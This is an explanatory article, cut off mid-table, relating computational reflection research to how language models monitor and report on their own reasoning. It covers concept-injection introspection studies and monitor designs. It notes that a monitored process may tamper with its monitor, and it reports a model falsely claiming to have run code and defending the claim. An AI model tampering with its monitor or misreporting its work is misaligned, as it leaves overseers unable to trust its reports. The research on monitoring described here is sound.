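# What computational reflection research implies for AI systems that monitor their own reasoning

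## What are computational reflection and AI self-monitoring?

Computational reflection is the study of programs that can inspect and change how they run. The field dates from the early 1980s, when the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a dialect of the programming language Lisp in which a program can examine and alter the process that executes it. Tanter's 2009 review of the field, *Reflection and Open Implementations*, describes Smith as its pioneer.

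AI self-monitoring is a more recent practice in which a language model does a task and then checks its own work for errors or misconduct. Developers rely on these checks when they let an agent review its own code or decide whether its next action is safe. It therefore matters how much a system can find out about itself and how reliable its reports are. Reflection research produced fairly definite answers to these questions for ordinary programs. It is less clear whether those answers apply to language models, because nobody designed language models to be reflective.

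### Reflective systems

In *Computational reflection* (1988), the computer scientist Pattie Maes gives the most useful definition here: a reflective system is a computational system "which reasons about itself in a causally ...".

Most programs are about something outside themselves. In Maes's example, a program that steers a robot arm holds data that represent the arm's position. The data and the arm are causally connected in both directions. If somebody pushes the arm, the data change to match, and if the program changes the data, the arm moves. A reflective system holds data about itself that are causally connected to it in the same way. Maes calls these structures together the self-representation. The system can use it to answer questions about its own state and edit it to change how it runs.

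The object level is the computation that does the task, and the meta level is computation about that computation. Maes notes in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* that ordinary software does a lot of meta-level work, such as keeping performance statistics, tracing its own steps for debugging, and deciding which computation to pursue next.

Psychologists describe human metacognition with the same two levels, and a separate line of AI research took the scheme from them. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) review 36 architectures that keep records of their own processing in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, and complain that many of the designers drew directly on psychology and reinvented what earlier systems already had. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) apply the vocabulary to generative AI in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework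 for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. They use "self-monitoring" to mean a functional capacity that doesn't imply conscious awareness, and they count it as metacognitive only if the system can use what it tracks to evaluate or control what it does next.

### Smith's three requirements

Lisp programs could refer to themselves long before 3-Lisp. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith argued that self-reference alone does not let a program reason about itself in any substantial way, and set out three further requirements.

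A reflective system needs an account of itself embedded within it, a theory it can use to describe its own operation. It also needs a causal link between that account and the system, so that changes in either one produce matching changes in the other. Smith wrote that without such a link, the account is as useless as a drunk's speech on the evils of drink when he doesn't notice that it applies to him. Finally, the system needs a vantage point far enough from its own activity to see it and close enough to make out the details that matter.

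Smith's example of a canoeist illustrates all three requirements. The canoeist capsizes in rapids, swims ashore, and wants to know what went wrong. Answering that takes a description of the particular stroke at that moment, not a general self-description. The bank gives the canoeist a place to stand and think. The thinking is useful only if it changes how the canoeist paddles on the next run.

The vantage point is the easiest requirement to overlook. Smith's example of one that is too close is the debugger, a tool that shows a programmer what a program is doing while it runs. A debugger often keeps its own records in the same memory as the program it examines, so its builders have to design it to work around those records. A model of Lisp written in Lisp is too far away, because it describes how programs run but isn't connected to the one that is running. 3-Lisp avoids both problems by running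 reflective code one level up, in a stack of processors that each run the one below (the reflective tower).

### A monitor that catches a stack overflow

Maes gives a small working case from Zeta-LISP, another Lisp dialect. A function searches a graph in which each node may have a father node and inherit attributes from it. Given a node and an attribute, the function proceeds as follows:

1. If the node has the attribute, return the node.
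2. Otherwise, if the node has a father, run the same search on the father.
3. If it has no father, return "nothing found".

Each repetition of step 2 takes up space on the stack, the region of memory where Lisp records unfinished calls. Suppose a user mistakenly enters B as A's father, C as B's father, and A as C's father. A search for an attribute that none of them has then cycles through A, B, and C until the stack overflows.

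The programmer guards against this with a monitor. The search function tells Lisp to watch for a stack overflow and call a second procedure, the handler, if one occurs. A very long but sound chain of fathers would also cause an overflow, so the handler checks whether the graph is circular. It walks up the chain from the starting node, listing every node it visits. If it reaches a node already on the list, the graph is circular, and the handler prints an error message and abandons the search. If it reaches a node with no father, the graph is merely large, and the handler resumes the search with a bigger stack.

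Here the search is the object level and the handler is the meta level. The system represents itself only through an overflow signal and its error record. The causal connection still runs both ways, because a real overflow produces the signal and the handler's command to enlarge the stack changes the real stack.

Maes wrote the handler as a loop because a handler that called itself, as the search does, would also have overflowed the stack. An AI monitor that depends on the same resource as the process it watches can likewise fail at the same moment and for the same reason. This kind of monitor also misses any fault that sends no signal. If the programmer rewrote the search as a loop, a circular graph would keep it running forever without overflowing the stack, so the handler would never start.

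### Static and dynamic access

Maes distinguishes a reflective architecture from a meta-level architecture, which supports programs about *other* programs. The main difference is that a meta-level architecture gives only static access to a program's representation, whereas a reflective architecture gives dynamic access, so a program can consult and change its own representation while it runs. Maes judges static access more efficient but less general.

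In Tanter's examples, the class browser in a programming editor needs only the program's structure as written, while a debugger also needs its behaviour, meaning the calls in progress and the contents of the stack. Tanter treats read and write access as a separate matter, so a tool may read everything in a running program without being able to change it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network with a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it passes the text so far through a fixed series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The system then picks a token, appends it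 to the text and runs the network again.

Within a single pass, information flows in one direction. A later pass can draw on the activations for earlier tokens, but only the written token returns to the start of the network. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) stress in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that when a model appears to go back over its own thinking, it is looping over its written text, not the machinery that produced it.

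A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones, and these models revise earlier steps without being told to, a behavior that *ReflCtrl* (2025) traces to training. The written steps make a solution easier to check, but *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they may not faithfully explain the answer.

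By the standards of Smith and Maes, an ordinary language model is not reflective by construction. It does not change its weights while it runs, as Koch (2026) observes in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, and Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models have access to their weights at all. An engineer can read and edit every weight, but Koch argues that what a designer can see in a system does not show what the system itself represents. Koch also holds that a self-description counts as reflection only if it plays a causal role in what the system does.

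Training may still have produced some self-representation that nobody planned. The test is whether a language model can introspect, which means that its internal state causes its report about that state, and that the model has not simply inferred the report from text anyone could read. When a model writes "I am unsure about this", the wording alone doesn't show whether it is reporting a state or repeating what people tend to write in such places.

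### Self-monitors and external monitors

The monitored process is the computation whose reasoning or behavior somebody wants to check. A self-monitor shares that process's weights, while an external monitor is a separate model, program or person.

Self-monitors come in several forms. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares three, in which a model rates its action within the same reply, in a later turn when asked, or in a fresh conversation where the action appears in the user's message. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an observer, a separate role inside the model that researchers train only to answer questions about the assistant accurately. The paper also tests external monitors, including activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model from its activations. *VIGIL* (2025) describes another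 external monitor, a persistent software layer that reviews an agent's past behaviour and proposes repairs to its prompts and code.

| Arrangement | Who computes the verdict | What it reads | What it shares with the monitored process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitor, same reply | The model, before its reply ends | The conversation and its own output so far | Weights, context, activations |
| Self-monitor, later turn | The model, answering a follow-up question | The conversation, with the action as its own earlier turn | Weights, context, activations |
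| Self-monitor, fresh context | The same model in a new conversation | The action or transcript, as text from a user | Weights only |
| Self-monitor, observer role | The same model in a separately trained role | The transcript and the activations behind it | Weights, context, activations |
| Activation oracle | A separately trained reader | Activations from the monitored model | Usually most of the weights |
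| External transcript monitor | Another model | The transcript | Nothing beyond the text |
| Runtime layer (VIGIL) | A separate program alongside the agent | The agent's past behaviour | No context; it can propose changes to prompts and code |
| Human review or automatic tests | A person or a test program | The transcript, or effects such as changed files | Nothing beyond the record |

An assistant answering a follow-up question has access to the same information as the observer, but the two are trained differently, which can matter a good deal. In one case from the observer paper, the assistant, Qwen3.6-27B, claimed to have run code it had never run, and stood by the claim when the user asked about it. The observer, reading the same conversation, identified the claim as false. So a poor self-report does not show that the model lacked access to the information.

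Two entries are borderline. An activation oracle is external mainly in function, since researchers usually build it as a small add-on to the model it reads. The observer shares the assistant's weights only approximately in the paper's main tests, because its training altered the model slightly and the transcripts came from the model before that training.

Maes's distinction also doesn't fully match the table. An external monitor that reads a finished transcript resembles a meta-level architecture, in which one system reasons statically about another. But an external monitor can also read activations while the process runs, which gives it dynamic access to a system other than itself. A comparison of monitors for language models therefore has to track separately whether the monitor is the same system as the one it monitors and whether it has live access.

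### How researchers score a monitor

The usual measure of a monitor is AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a monitor gives three bad transcripts suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two good ones 0.5 and 0.2. The bad transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good transcript (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The suspicion score may be a probability that the monitor states, or the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes".

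AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks bad actions above harmless ones. If a monitor that rates risk from 0 to 10 starts rating every action two points lower, its AUROC doesn't change, but a rule that blocks everything above 5 now lets more bad actions through. A monitor with a high AUROC can therefore still fail in use if someone set the threshold on the wrong data.

### Four predictions

Reflection research suggests four predictions about AI systems that monitor themselves, all unproven for neural networks. They come from work on programs whose designers built in the self-representation, so any of them could fail for a system that acquired its self-knowledge, if it has any, through training.

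1. Self-knowledge is partial. Maes holds that no representation contains complete information about its subject, that a system can inspect and change only what its self-representation has terms for (theory relativity), and that some part, the kernel, must stay closed to inspection and change. A self-monitor should then have blind spots that more effort with the same self-representation will not remove.
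2. The regress can be stopped. If every monitor needs a monitor, the series seems never to end, yet Smith showed that a finite machine can run a reflective tower that is infinite in principle.
3. Monitoring costs something. Maes already counted lost efficiency as the price of dynamic access. For a language model the price could be time, computation or quality of work on the task itself.
4. A writable monitor cannot be relied on. Since a causal connection runs in both directions, a process that can reach its own meta level can also change it. Tampering is any change by the monitored process to its monitor, to the monitor's inputs or to the handling of its verdicts. Where tampering is possible, a clean verdict may mean that the process behaved well, or that it got to the monitor first.

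## How much can a reflective program know about itself?

A reflective program may have very little information about itself, but that information can be exactly right. This is because 3-Lisp and similar languages supply the self-representation by giving each program access to the interpreter running it, rather than a written description of the language that has to be kept up to date.

### Why the account is accurate

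An interpreter is a program that runs other programs by working out the value of one expression after another. Lisp programs have the same format as Lisp data, so a programmer can write an interpreter for Lisp in Lisp. Computer scientists call such an interpreter meta-circular.

Most meta-circular interpreters only model how a program runs. Smith points out that if a program inside one issues a command to quit, the interpreter itself keeps running. In 3-Lisp, the meta-circular interpreter actually runs the program. Maes calls this procedural reflection because the system's representation of itself is also the procedure that runs the program. The system uses the same representation to run and to reason about itself, so there is no separate representation that could become inaccurate.

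Smith makes a similar point about stack frames, the records of unfinished calls that a debugger reads. They always describe the running process accurately because the process depends on them to run.

A program accesses its interpreter through a reflective procedure. Unlike an ordinary procedure, a reflective procedure receives the environment, which lists the variables and their current values, and the continuation, which is what remains to be done with the result of the current expression.

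In Maes's example, the procedure looks up a variable and gives it the value 1 if it has none. The programmer sets x to 36 and asks for x divided by the result of applying the procedure to y:

1. The interpreter reaches the call. The environment has an entry for x but none for y. The continuation is "divide 36 by the result and return the answer".
2. The interpreter runs the procedure as part of itself and passes it the name y, the environment and the continuation.
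3. The procedure finds no entry for y, so it adds one with the value 1.
4. It passes 1 to the continuation, and the division gives 36.

If the programmer had set y to 12, the procedure would have found that value and the answer would have been 3. Either way, the procedure looks in the list that the interpreter uses, so it does not have to infer whether y has a value.

A reflective procedure can also discard the continuation, so that the rest of the computation never runs. Smith defines a three-line procedure, QUIT, that does this.

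The claim that there is only one representation holds for the language as Smith defined it, but a real machine cannot run an endless tower of interpreters. Implementers instead write another interpreter that has to behave exactly as the tower would. A program's account of itself is only as accurate as the match between the language and this underlying code. In 1984 Smith still listed proving his implementation correct as future work. In *Computational Reflections* (2026), he credits his colleague Jim des Rivières with finding and fixing a bug in the implementation code from Smith's dissertation.

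Maes warns that while reflection makes a system's workings more explicit to the system itself, it makes them less clear to programmers and users. Once a program can change its own interpreter, people can no longer reliably tell from its source text what it will do.

### Theory relativity

A program can describe itself only in the terms its self-representation provides, so its account can be accurate and still leave a great deal out. Maes illustrates this limit, called theory relativity, with three interpreters that a Lisp system might use as its self-representation.

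| Interpreter | What it exposes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One-line: hands everything to the built-in evaluator | The program, the interpreter as a single unit, the environment, the continuation | How the evaluator works inside |
| Case-by-case: has a rule for each kind of expression | How numbers, variables, quoted expressions and function calls get their values; the environment | The continuation |
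| Register-level: spells out each machine step | Registers and memory addresses, and so the time and space a program uses | The interpreter's recursive behavior |

With the one-line interpreter, a program can add a step before or after every evaluation, for example to keep a log, but it cannot change how evaluation works. With the case-by-case interpreter it can, and Maes uses this to change how functions find their variables. Suppose a function adds its argument a to a variable b, and a program calls it at a point where b is 5. Under Maes's original rules, the function can use only its own argument, so b has no value inside it. She replaces one part of the rule for function calls so that the function can also use every variable that has a value at the point of the call, including b.

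A more detailed interpreter does not always reveal everything that a simpler one does. The case-by-case interpreter, for example, evaluates a nested expression by calling itself. The record of what remains to be done is then on the stack of whatever is running the interpreter, and the interpreter's own code cannot refer to it.

Smith wrote two versions of an interpreter for 2-Lisp, the non-reflective forerunner of 3-Lisp, which differ only in whether the continuation is explicit. He notes that reflective procedures built on the version without an explicit continuation could not affect the order in which things happen. A programmer could still write a procedure to check whether a variable has a value, since that needs only the environment, but could not write QUIT.

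The kind of self-knowledge a program needs depends on its task, and more detail is not always better. The register-level interpreter suits a program that needs to cut its memory use, but it is a poor guide to which function called which. Examining itself harder in the same terms does not help a program either. Smith writes in his later book that a system with a modest theory of itself is likely to have modest reflective powers.

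Designers have a good reason to hide some of a language's workings from programs, because doing so can keep the programs short. *Computational Reflection and Open Systems*, a 1994 thesis chapter, describes the trade-off through a program that multiplies the numbers at the tips of a tree. If the language supports recursion, the program can be very short, because the language uses a hidden stack to track the branches still to visit. But if one tip holds a zero, the product must be zero, and the short program has no simple way to skip the remaining work. A programmer could manage the stack by hand, but the program would be longer. The chapter's preferred solution is to keep the stack hidden until a program needs it, let the program empty it, and then hide it again. This works only if the designer foresaw that somebody would want access to the stack.

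### Incompleteness and the kernel

Maes states her other two limits in a footnote, without proof. The claim that every representation is incomplete can apply even to a small program, because the full text of an interpreter is not the same as the interpreter running. 3-Lisp illustrates the difference. It makes the environment and the continuation explicit, but it cannot represent what Smith calls the animating agency, meaning whatever makes the code run. Smith attributes this to the lack of a theory of what a process is, which left no terms for describing one.

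Maes thinks the kernel has to stay closed because a system can modify itself only so far and still run. She compares this to bootstrapping, the problem of starting a system that needs part of itself to be running already. For instance, a program that replaces its own rule for function calls may need to call functions while it installs the replacement.

The kernel and theory relativity limit a program's self-knowledge in different ways. If a self-representation lacks a term, a designer can supply a richer representation. A designer can also shrink or move the kernel, but if Maes is right, some part of the program will always remain closed to reflection.

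### Declarative reflection

In procedural reflection, the same self-representation has to run the system efficiently and give it a good basis for reasoning about itself. Maes observes that these requirements often conflict. For example, an interpreter contains every step needed to evaluate an expression, but it does not specify that a search must finish within a second or fit within a certain amount of memory.

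Declarative reflection separates describing the system from running it. The self-representation is a set of statements about the system, and a separate implementation runs it. The statements can cover whatever is worth reasoning about without describing the whole system. But nothing makes them true automatically. If one sets a time limit, for example, the interpreter has to find a way to meet it. Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build such systems, and named only two attempts.

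Maes treats the distinction as a continuum and places FOL, a logic system by Richard Weyhrauch, somewhere in the middle. FOL uses one technique to keep its self-representation accurate and another, which Weyhrauch called reflection principles, to ensure that conclusions drawn from that representation affect the system. Maes remarks that it is difficult to prove that the two techniques together keep the system and its self-representation consistent.

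A small logic program shows what a reflection principle does. One theory contains John's beliefs that all Greeks are human and that Socrates is a Greek. The rule that humans are mortal is not in John's theory but in a second one, which contains the programmer's own beliefs. A third theory, about John's reasoning, includes the assumption that John uses the same rules of inference as the programmer. From this, the program derives that John can prove Socrates is mortal, which is false until the interpreter adds "Socrates is mortal" to John's theory. Without that step, the program's description of John's reasoning would be inaccurate.

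### Smith's stricter sense of reflection

So far this section has covered only a program's knowledge of its own internal workings. Maes reports that Smith adopted a stricter definition of reflection in *Varieties of Self-Reference* (1986). He used "introspection" for what she calls reflection, and kept the word "reflective" for systems that can also represent themselves in relation to the world around them. Such a system could consider, for example, whether its data accurately represent the things they are supposed to describe.

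A program that correctly reports its own state can still draw a wrong conclusion about the world. Maes quotes an example from EMYCIN, a tool for building expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that capture specialist knowledge. Under one medical rule, if the system does not know whether any factors interfere with the patient's bleeding, it concludes that there definitely are none. EMYCIN applies this rule only after every ordinary rule that might settle the question has failed. The system correctly detects that it lacks an answer, but its conclusion about the patient follows only if the ordinary rules would have caught any such factor. The rule has no terms for expressing that condition, so the system cannot use it to check whether the conclusion is justified.

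Smith gives an example from a university database. Suppose someone accidentally gives Michigan State and Montana State the same label, MSU. A program that checks whether two students attend the same university will then answer "true" when one attends Michigan State and the other attends Montana State. If the program could inspect every step it took, it would find that it had compared the two labels correctly. To find the mistake, it would have to represent the link between a label and a university.

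By this standard 3-Lisp was not reflective, because it represented only its own programs and structures, and some mathematical objects. Smith planned a successor, 4-Lisp, that would also represent its dealings with the outside world, but never completed it. In 1988 Maes wrote that nobody had yet built a system that was reflective in the stricter sense.

### A test for any self-monitor

The contrast between procedural and declarative reflection provides a test of whether the account a self-monitoring system relies on is the mechanism itself or a separate description that can stop matching the mechanism.

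One way to apply the test is to imagine someone editing the program's account of itself to make it false. In 3-Lisp this is impossible for the parts the account covers, because editing the interpreter changes how the program runs, so the edited account is still true. If the account is a separate description, an edit may make it wrong without changing how the system runs. The account's accuracy then depends on what keeps it in agreement with the system, and how reliably.

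The test covers only accuracy. An account can be the mechanism itself and still have no term for the fault that matters, just as the case-by-case interpreter has no term for the continuation. It can also contain nothing about the world, as in the MSU case.

A single system can give different answers for different parts of its self-representation. Maes describes a record, of a kind common in the expert systems of the 1980s, that stores John's age along with several entries about the stored value:

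- **Whether anyone may modify the value.** The interpreter consults this entry before it allows a change. The entry is part of the mechanism, so if somebody switches it to "no", the value really is locked.
- **Where the current value came from.** This is a second description. The interpreter rewrites it whenever somebody sets a new value, so it stays correct as long as every change goes through the interpreter. A change made directly in memory would leave it out of date.
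- **What the item means.** This is a line of text stating that the item represents John's age. If a programmer started using the item to store something else, the text would stay the same, and the interpreter would have no way to detect the error.

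## Can language models observe their own internal states?

Language models can sometimes detect when researchers change their activations, and some can also name what the researchers added, but neither ability is reliable. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. By the test at the end of the previous section, a model's report about itself is separate from the mechanism it describes, even though both are part of the same network's processing. The report's accuracy therefore depends on how reliably the internal state causes it.

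Asking a language model about its internal states does not establish whether it can observe them. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work. To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the report changes too.

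### Planting a concept in the activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models, using a technique called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The remaining list of numbers, a vector, represents bread in particular.
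3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add the vector to the model's activations as it reads the question and replies. On control trials, add nothing.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because an injected vector also pushes a model to write about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model first denied detecting anything, wrote the word where it made no sense, and then changed its answer.

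Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and never reported an injection in 100 control trials. The injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. This is a problem for self-monitoring because a deployed model would rarely be told which fault to look for.

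In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's reply. In the next turn, Opus 4.1 called the reply an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether the reply was its own.

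Other models have trouble with a simpler version of this task. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a series of word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked later who had supplied each word, the models correctly attributed an average of 66.4% of the user's words but only 47.6% of their own. This tests memory of a conversation, not access to internal states, but a system that monitors itself by reviewing its actions in a later turn needs that memory too.

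### Why detecting and naming come apart

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, detects an injection. The researchers used 500 concepts, and with their standard settings the model detected about 39% of injections and raised no false alarms.

They then broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that each respond to a particular kind of content, and found two groups involved in detection. Features they call gates, in the later layers, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. Features they call evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection, respond to disturbances and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each contributing a little. Some are specific to a subject, such as those for geological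 terms, which respond to "granite". If the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injection instead of giving its default "No".

The researchers tested this account by intervening on the gates. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their values from control trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into runs with no injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

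Detection requires the model to register that its activations do not fit the context, but not to identify the cause. Naming the concept relies mostly on different, later layers, and it can be quite direct, since adding a bread vector near the end of the network makes the word "bread" more likely. When the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2%.

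The overflow signal in Maes's graph search did not reveal its cause either, but her handler then checked for the cause. A language model may just guess. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models often detect an anomaly and then make up what it was. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise describes detection as far more reliable than identification. A model's report of an anomaly may therefore be a good reason to investigate even when its explanation is wrong.

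This mechanism seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, though nobody designed it. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection on roughly 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell trials with an injection from those without first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. What the pairs were about made little difference. This is some evidence that training might produce unplanned self-representation, but it covers only a narrow and artificial kind of event.

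### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can hold information about a concept injected into its processing and still output that no injection took place. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts as vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection in the next turn. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model could only detect it through the stored results of its earlier processing.

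When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The document thus made the model much more sensitive to injections, while increasing false alarms by 0.6 percentage points.

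Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, but dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, which suppressed the information about the injection just before the model answered.

The prompt did not help every model; the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The Qwen model was most accurate, at 84%, when meaningless filler text preceded a vaguely worded question. A prompt that wrongly said researchers had retrained the weights worked about as well as the accurate one, which suggests that the model could not tell what kind of change the researchers had made. Injections also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes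 have eyelids. Some of the effect may therefore be general uncertainty.

The Gemma researchers got similar improvements without changing the prompt. At a weaker injection strength, removing the activation direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single constant vector to add to the network, which raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Training that teaches assistants to deny having thoughts may therefore also teach them to deny accurate observations of their internal states.

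A model may not report a state even when that state changes its behavior. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that altered a model's behavior and that researchers could still decode at the point where the model formed its answer. With one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points, none of their methods produced more reports than matched controls did. The model could learn to name the state without error, so the information was there to report. If a developer asks a model whether anything is wrong, a "no" is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is.

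### What counts as introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the most detailed case against reading these results as introspection. They set two conditions for introspection. First, the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, which they call privileged access. Second, the model must represent something *about* those states, for instance that somebody altered them. They compare the second condition to reflection in programming languages.

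Concept injection satisfies the condition of privileged access by design. But on every injection trial the model's state is both altered and unusual, so a correct answer does not show which of these the model detected. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues told the model in a prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, still often reported an injection. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injection. Llama tended to report an injection, while Qwen tended to report no interference.

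Researchers re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the most common label. Success on the original task therefore did not require access to internal states.

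Their conclusion about injection fits the mechanism in Gemma, which is an anomaly detector. Whether an anomaly detector introspects depends on the definition. If introspection only requires that a state cause an accurate report without passing through readable text, then Opus 4.1 and Gemma introspect on some trials. If the model must also represent the state as its own, nobody has demonstrated introspection. Lindsey includes such a requirement and acknowledges having only indirect evidence that models meet it.

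Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold could pass the injection test. Maes's overflow monitor is hardly more sophisticated, and it does its job. The more serious problem for AI monitoring is that the alarm does not distinguish an odd prompt from a tampered network. These require different responses, and the alarm gives operators little help in choosing one.

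Comșa and Shanahan defend a weaker definition, which allows a model to work out its internal state from its own text. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the system picks each token. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote a plain fact and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer, so the model's report was caused by the state it described.

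But anyone who read the same sentence could have drawn the same conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports Song and colleagues' finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures. Self-reports of this kind may be accurate and useful, but a developer could get the same information from an external monitor that reads the transcript.

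### Training models to explain themselves

If a model has useful access to its own internal states, it should be easier to train that model to explain its behavior than to train another model to explain it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) tested this with Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A". The model trained to explain these answers had to predict whether each answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers could check the predictions by running the original model without the hint.

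| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The percentages are the shares of explanations that were right in every detail. Both trained explainers learned to explain the same target, so the gap between them suggests that sharing the target's network helps. The very low scores without training also show that models need training before they can use this ability.

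The experiment falls short of self-observation in two ways. Li and colleagues trained only the explainer and left the target model unchanged, so the explainer was describing an earlier version of itself. In the task about replacing activations, they also gave the explainer the relevant activations as input, as one would with an activation oracle. A closely related model may also do just as well as the model itself. In another task, which was to describe what features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the older Llama-3-8B scored about the same as Llama-3.1-8B, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B mostly did worse. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which doesn't require being the same system.

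Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) address the problem of the unchanged target in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior while penalizing it for behaving differently. Its behavior still drifted a little, so some of the training explanations became false. Where its original and current behavior differed, its explanations matched the current behavior 79% of the time for following hints, 82% for judging people in moral dilemmas, and 63% for refusing requests. A model that had only memorized the training explanations would have kept giving the outdated ones.

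To find out why, Guo and colleagues took pairs of prompts that led to different answers and copied activations from one to the other, one position at a time. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted its old behavior better than its new behavior. They take this as evidence that the explanation reuses the computation that produces the answer.

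This is the closest any of these experiments comes to 3-Lisp, where the same structure runs the program and describes it. Sharing a computation would help keep the description up to date, and the explanations followed further changes in behavior when the researchers trained on other goals at the same time. But the match was only partial and depended on how they trained the model.

It is also unclear whether the model inspects its own states. A model can predict what it would do without a hint by working through the question again without it. Singh and colleagues raise this point about earlier work on self-prediction, and regard such simulation as privileged access without any representation of the model's own states. Still, the results answer the sceptics on one point, because the model's account of itself in these tasks was better than another model's, even after the other model had trained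 on the same target.

### Confidence at the moment of an error

In practice, self-monitors mostly have to catch ordinary mistakes, not planted vectors. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the correct solution but not the confidence figures, then looked for the first error in each solution. It found errors in 2,017 solutions.

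The models' confidence barely changed when they made errors. It averaged at least 95% at the first error in every model. It fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of errors in Llama, and at no more than 1.6% in the others. Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution, because later steps are more likely to be off track. The step number alone detected errors better than the models' stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.692 to 0.739.

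Theron next cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same after correct steps, which showed what effect a false alarm would have.

| Model | Stated confidence at first error | AUROC within position | Wrong step, then correct answer (95% → 10%) | Sound step, then correct answer (95% → 10%) |
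|---|---|---|---|---|
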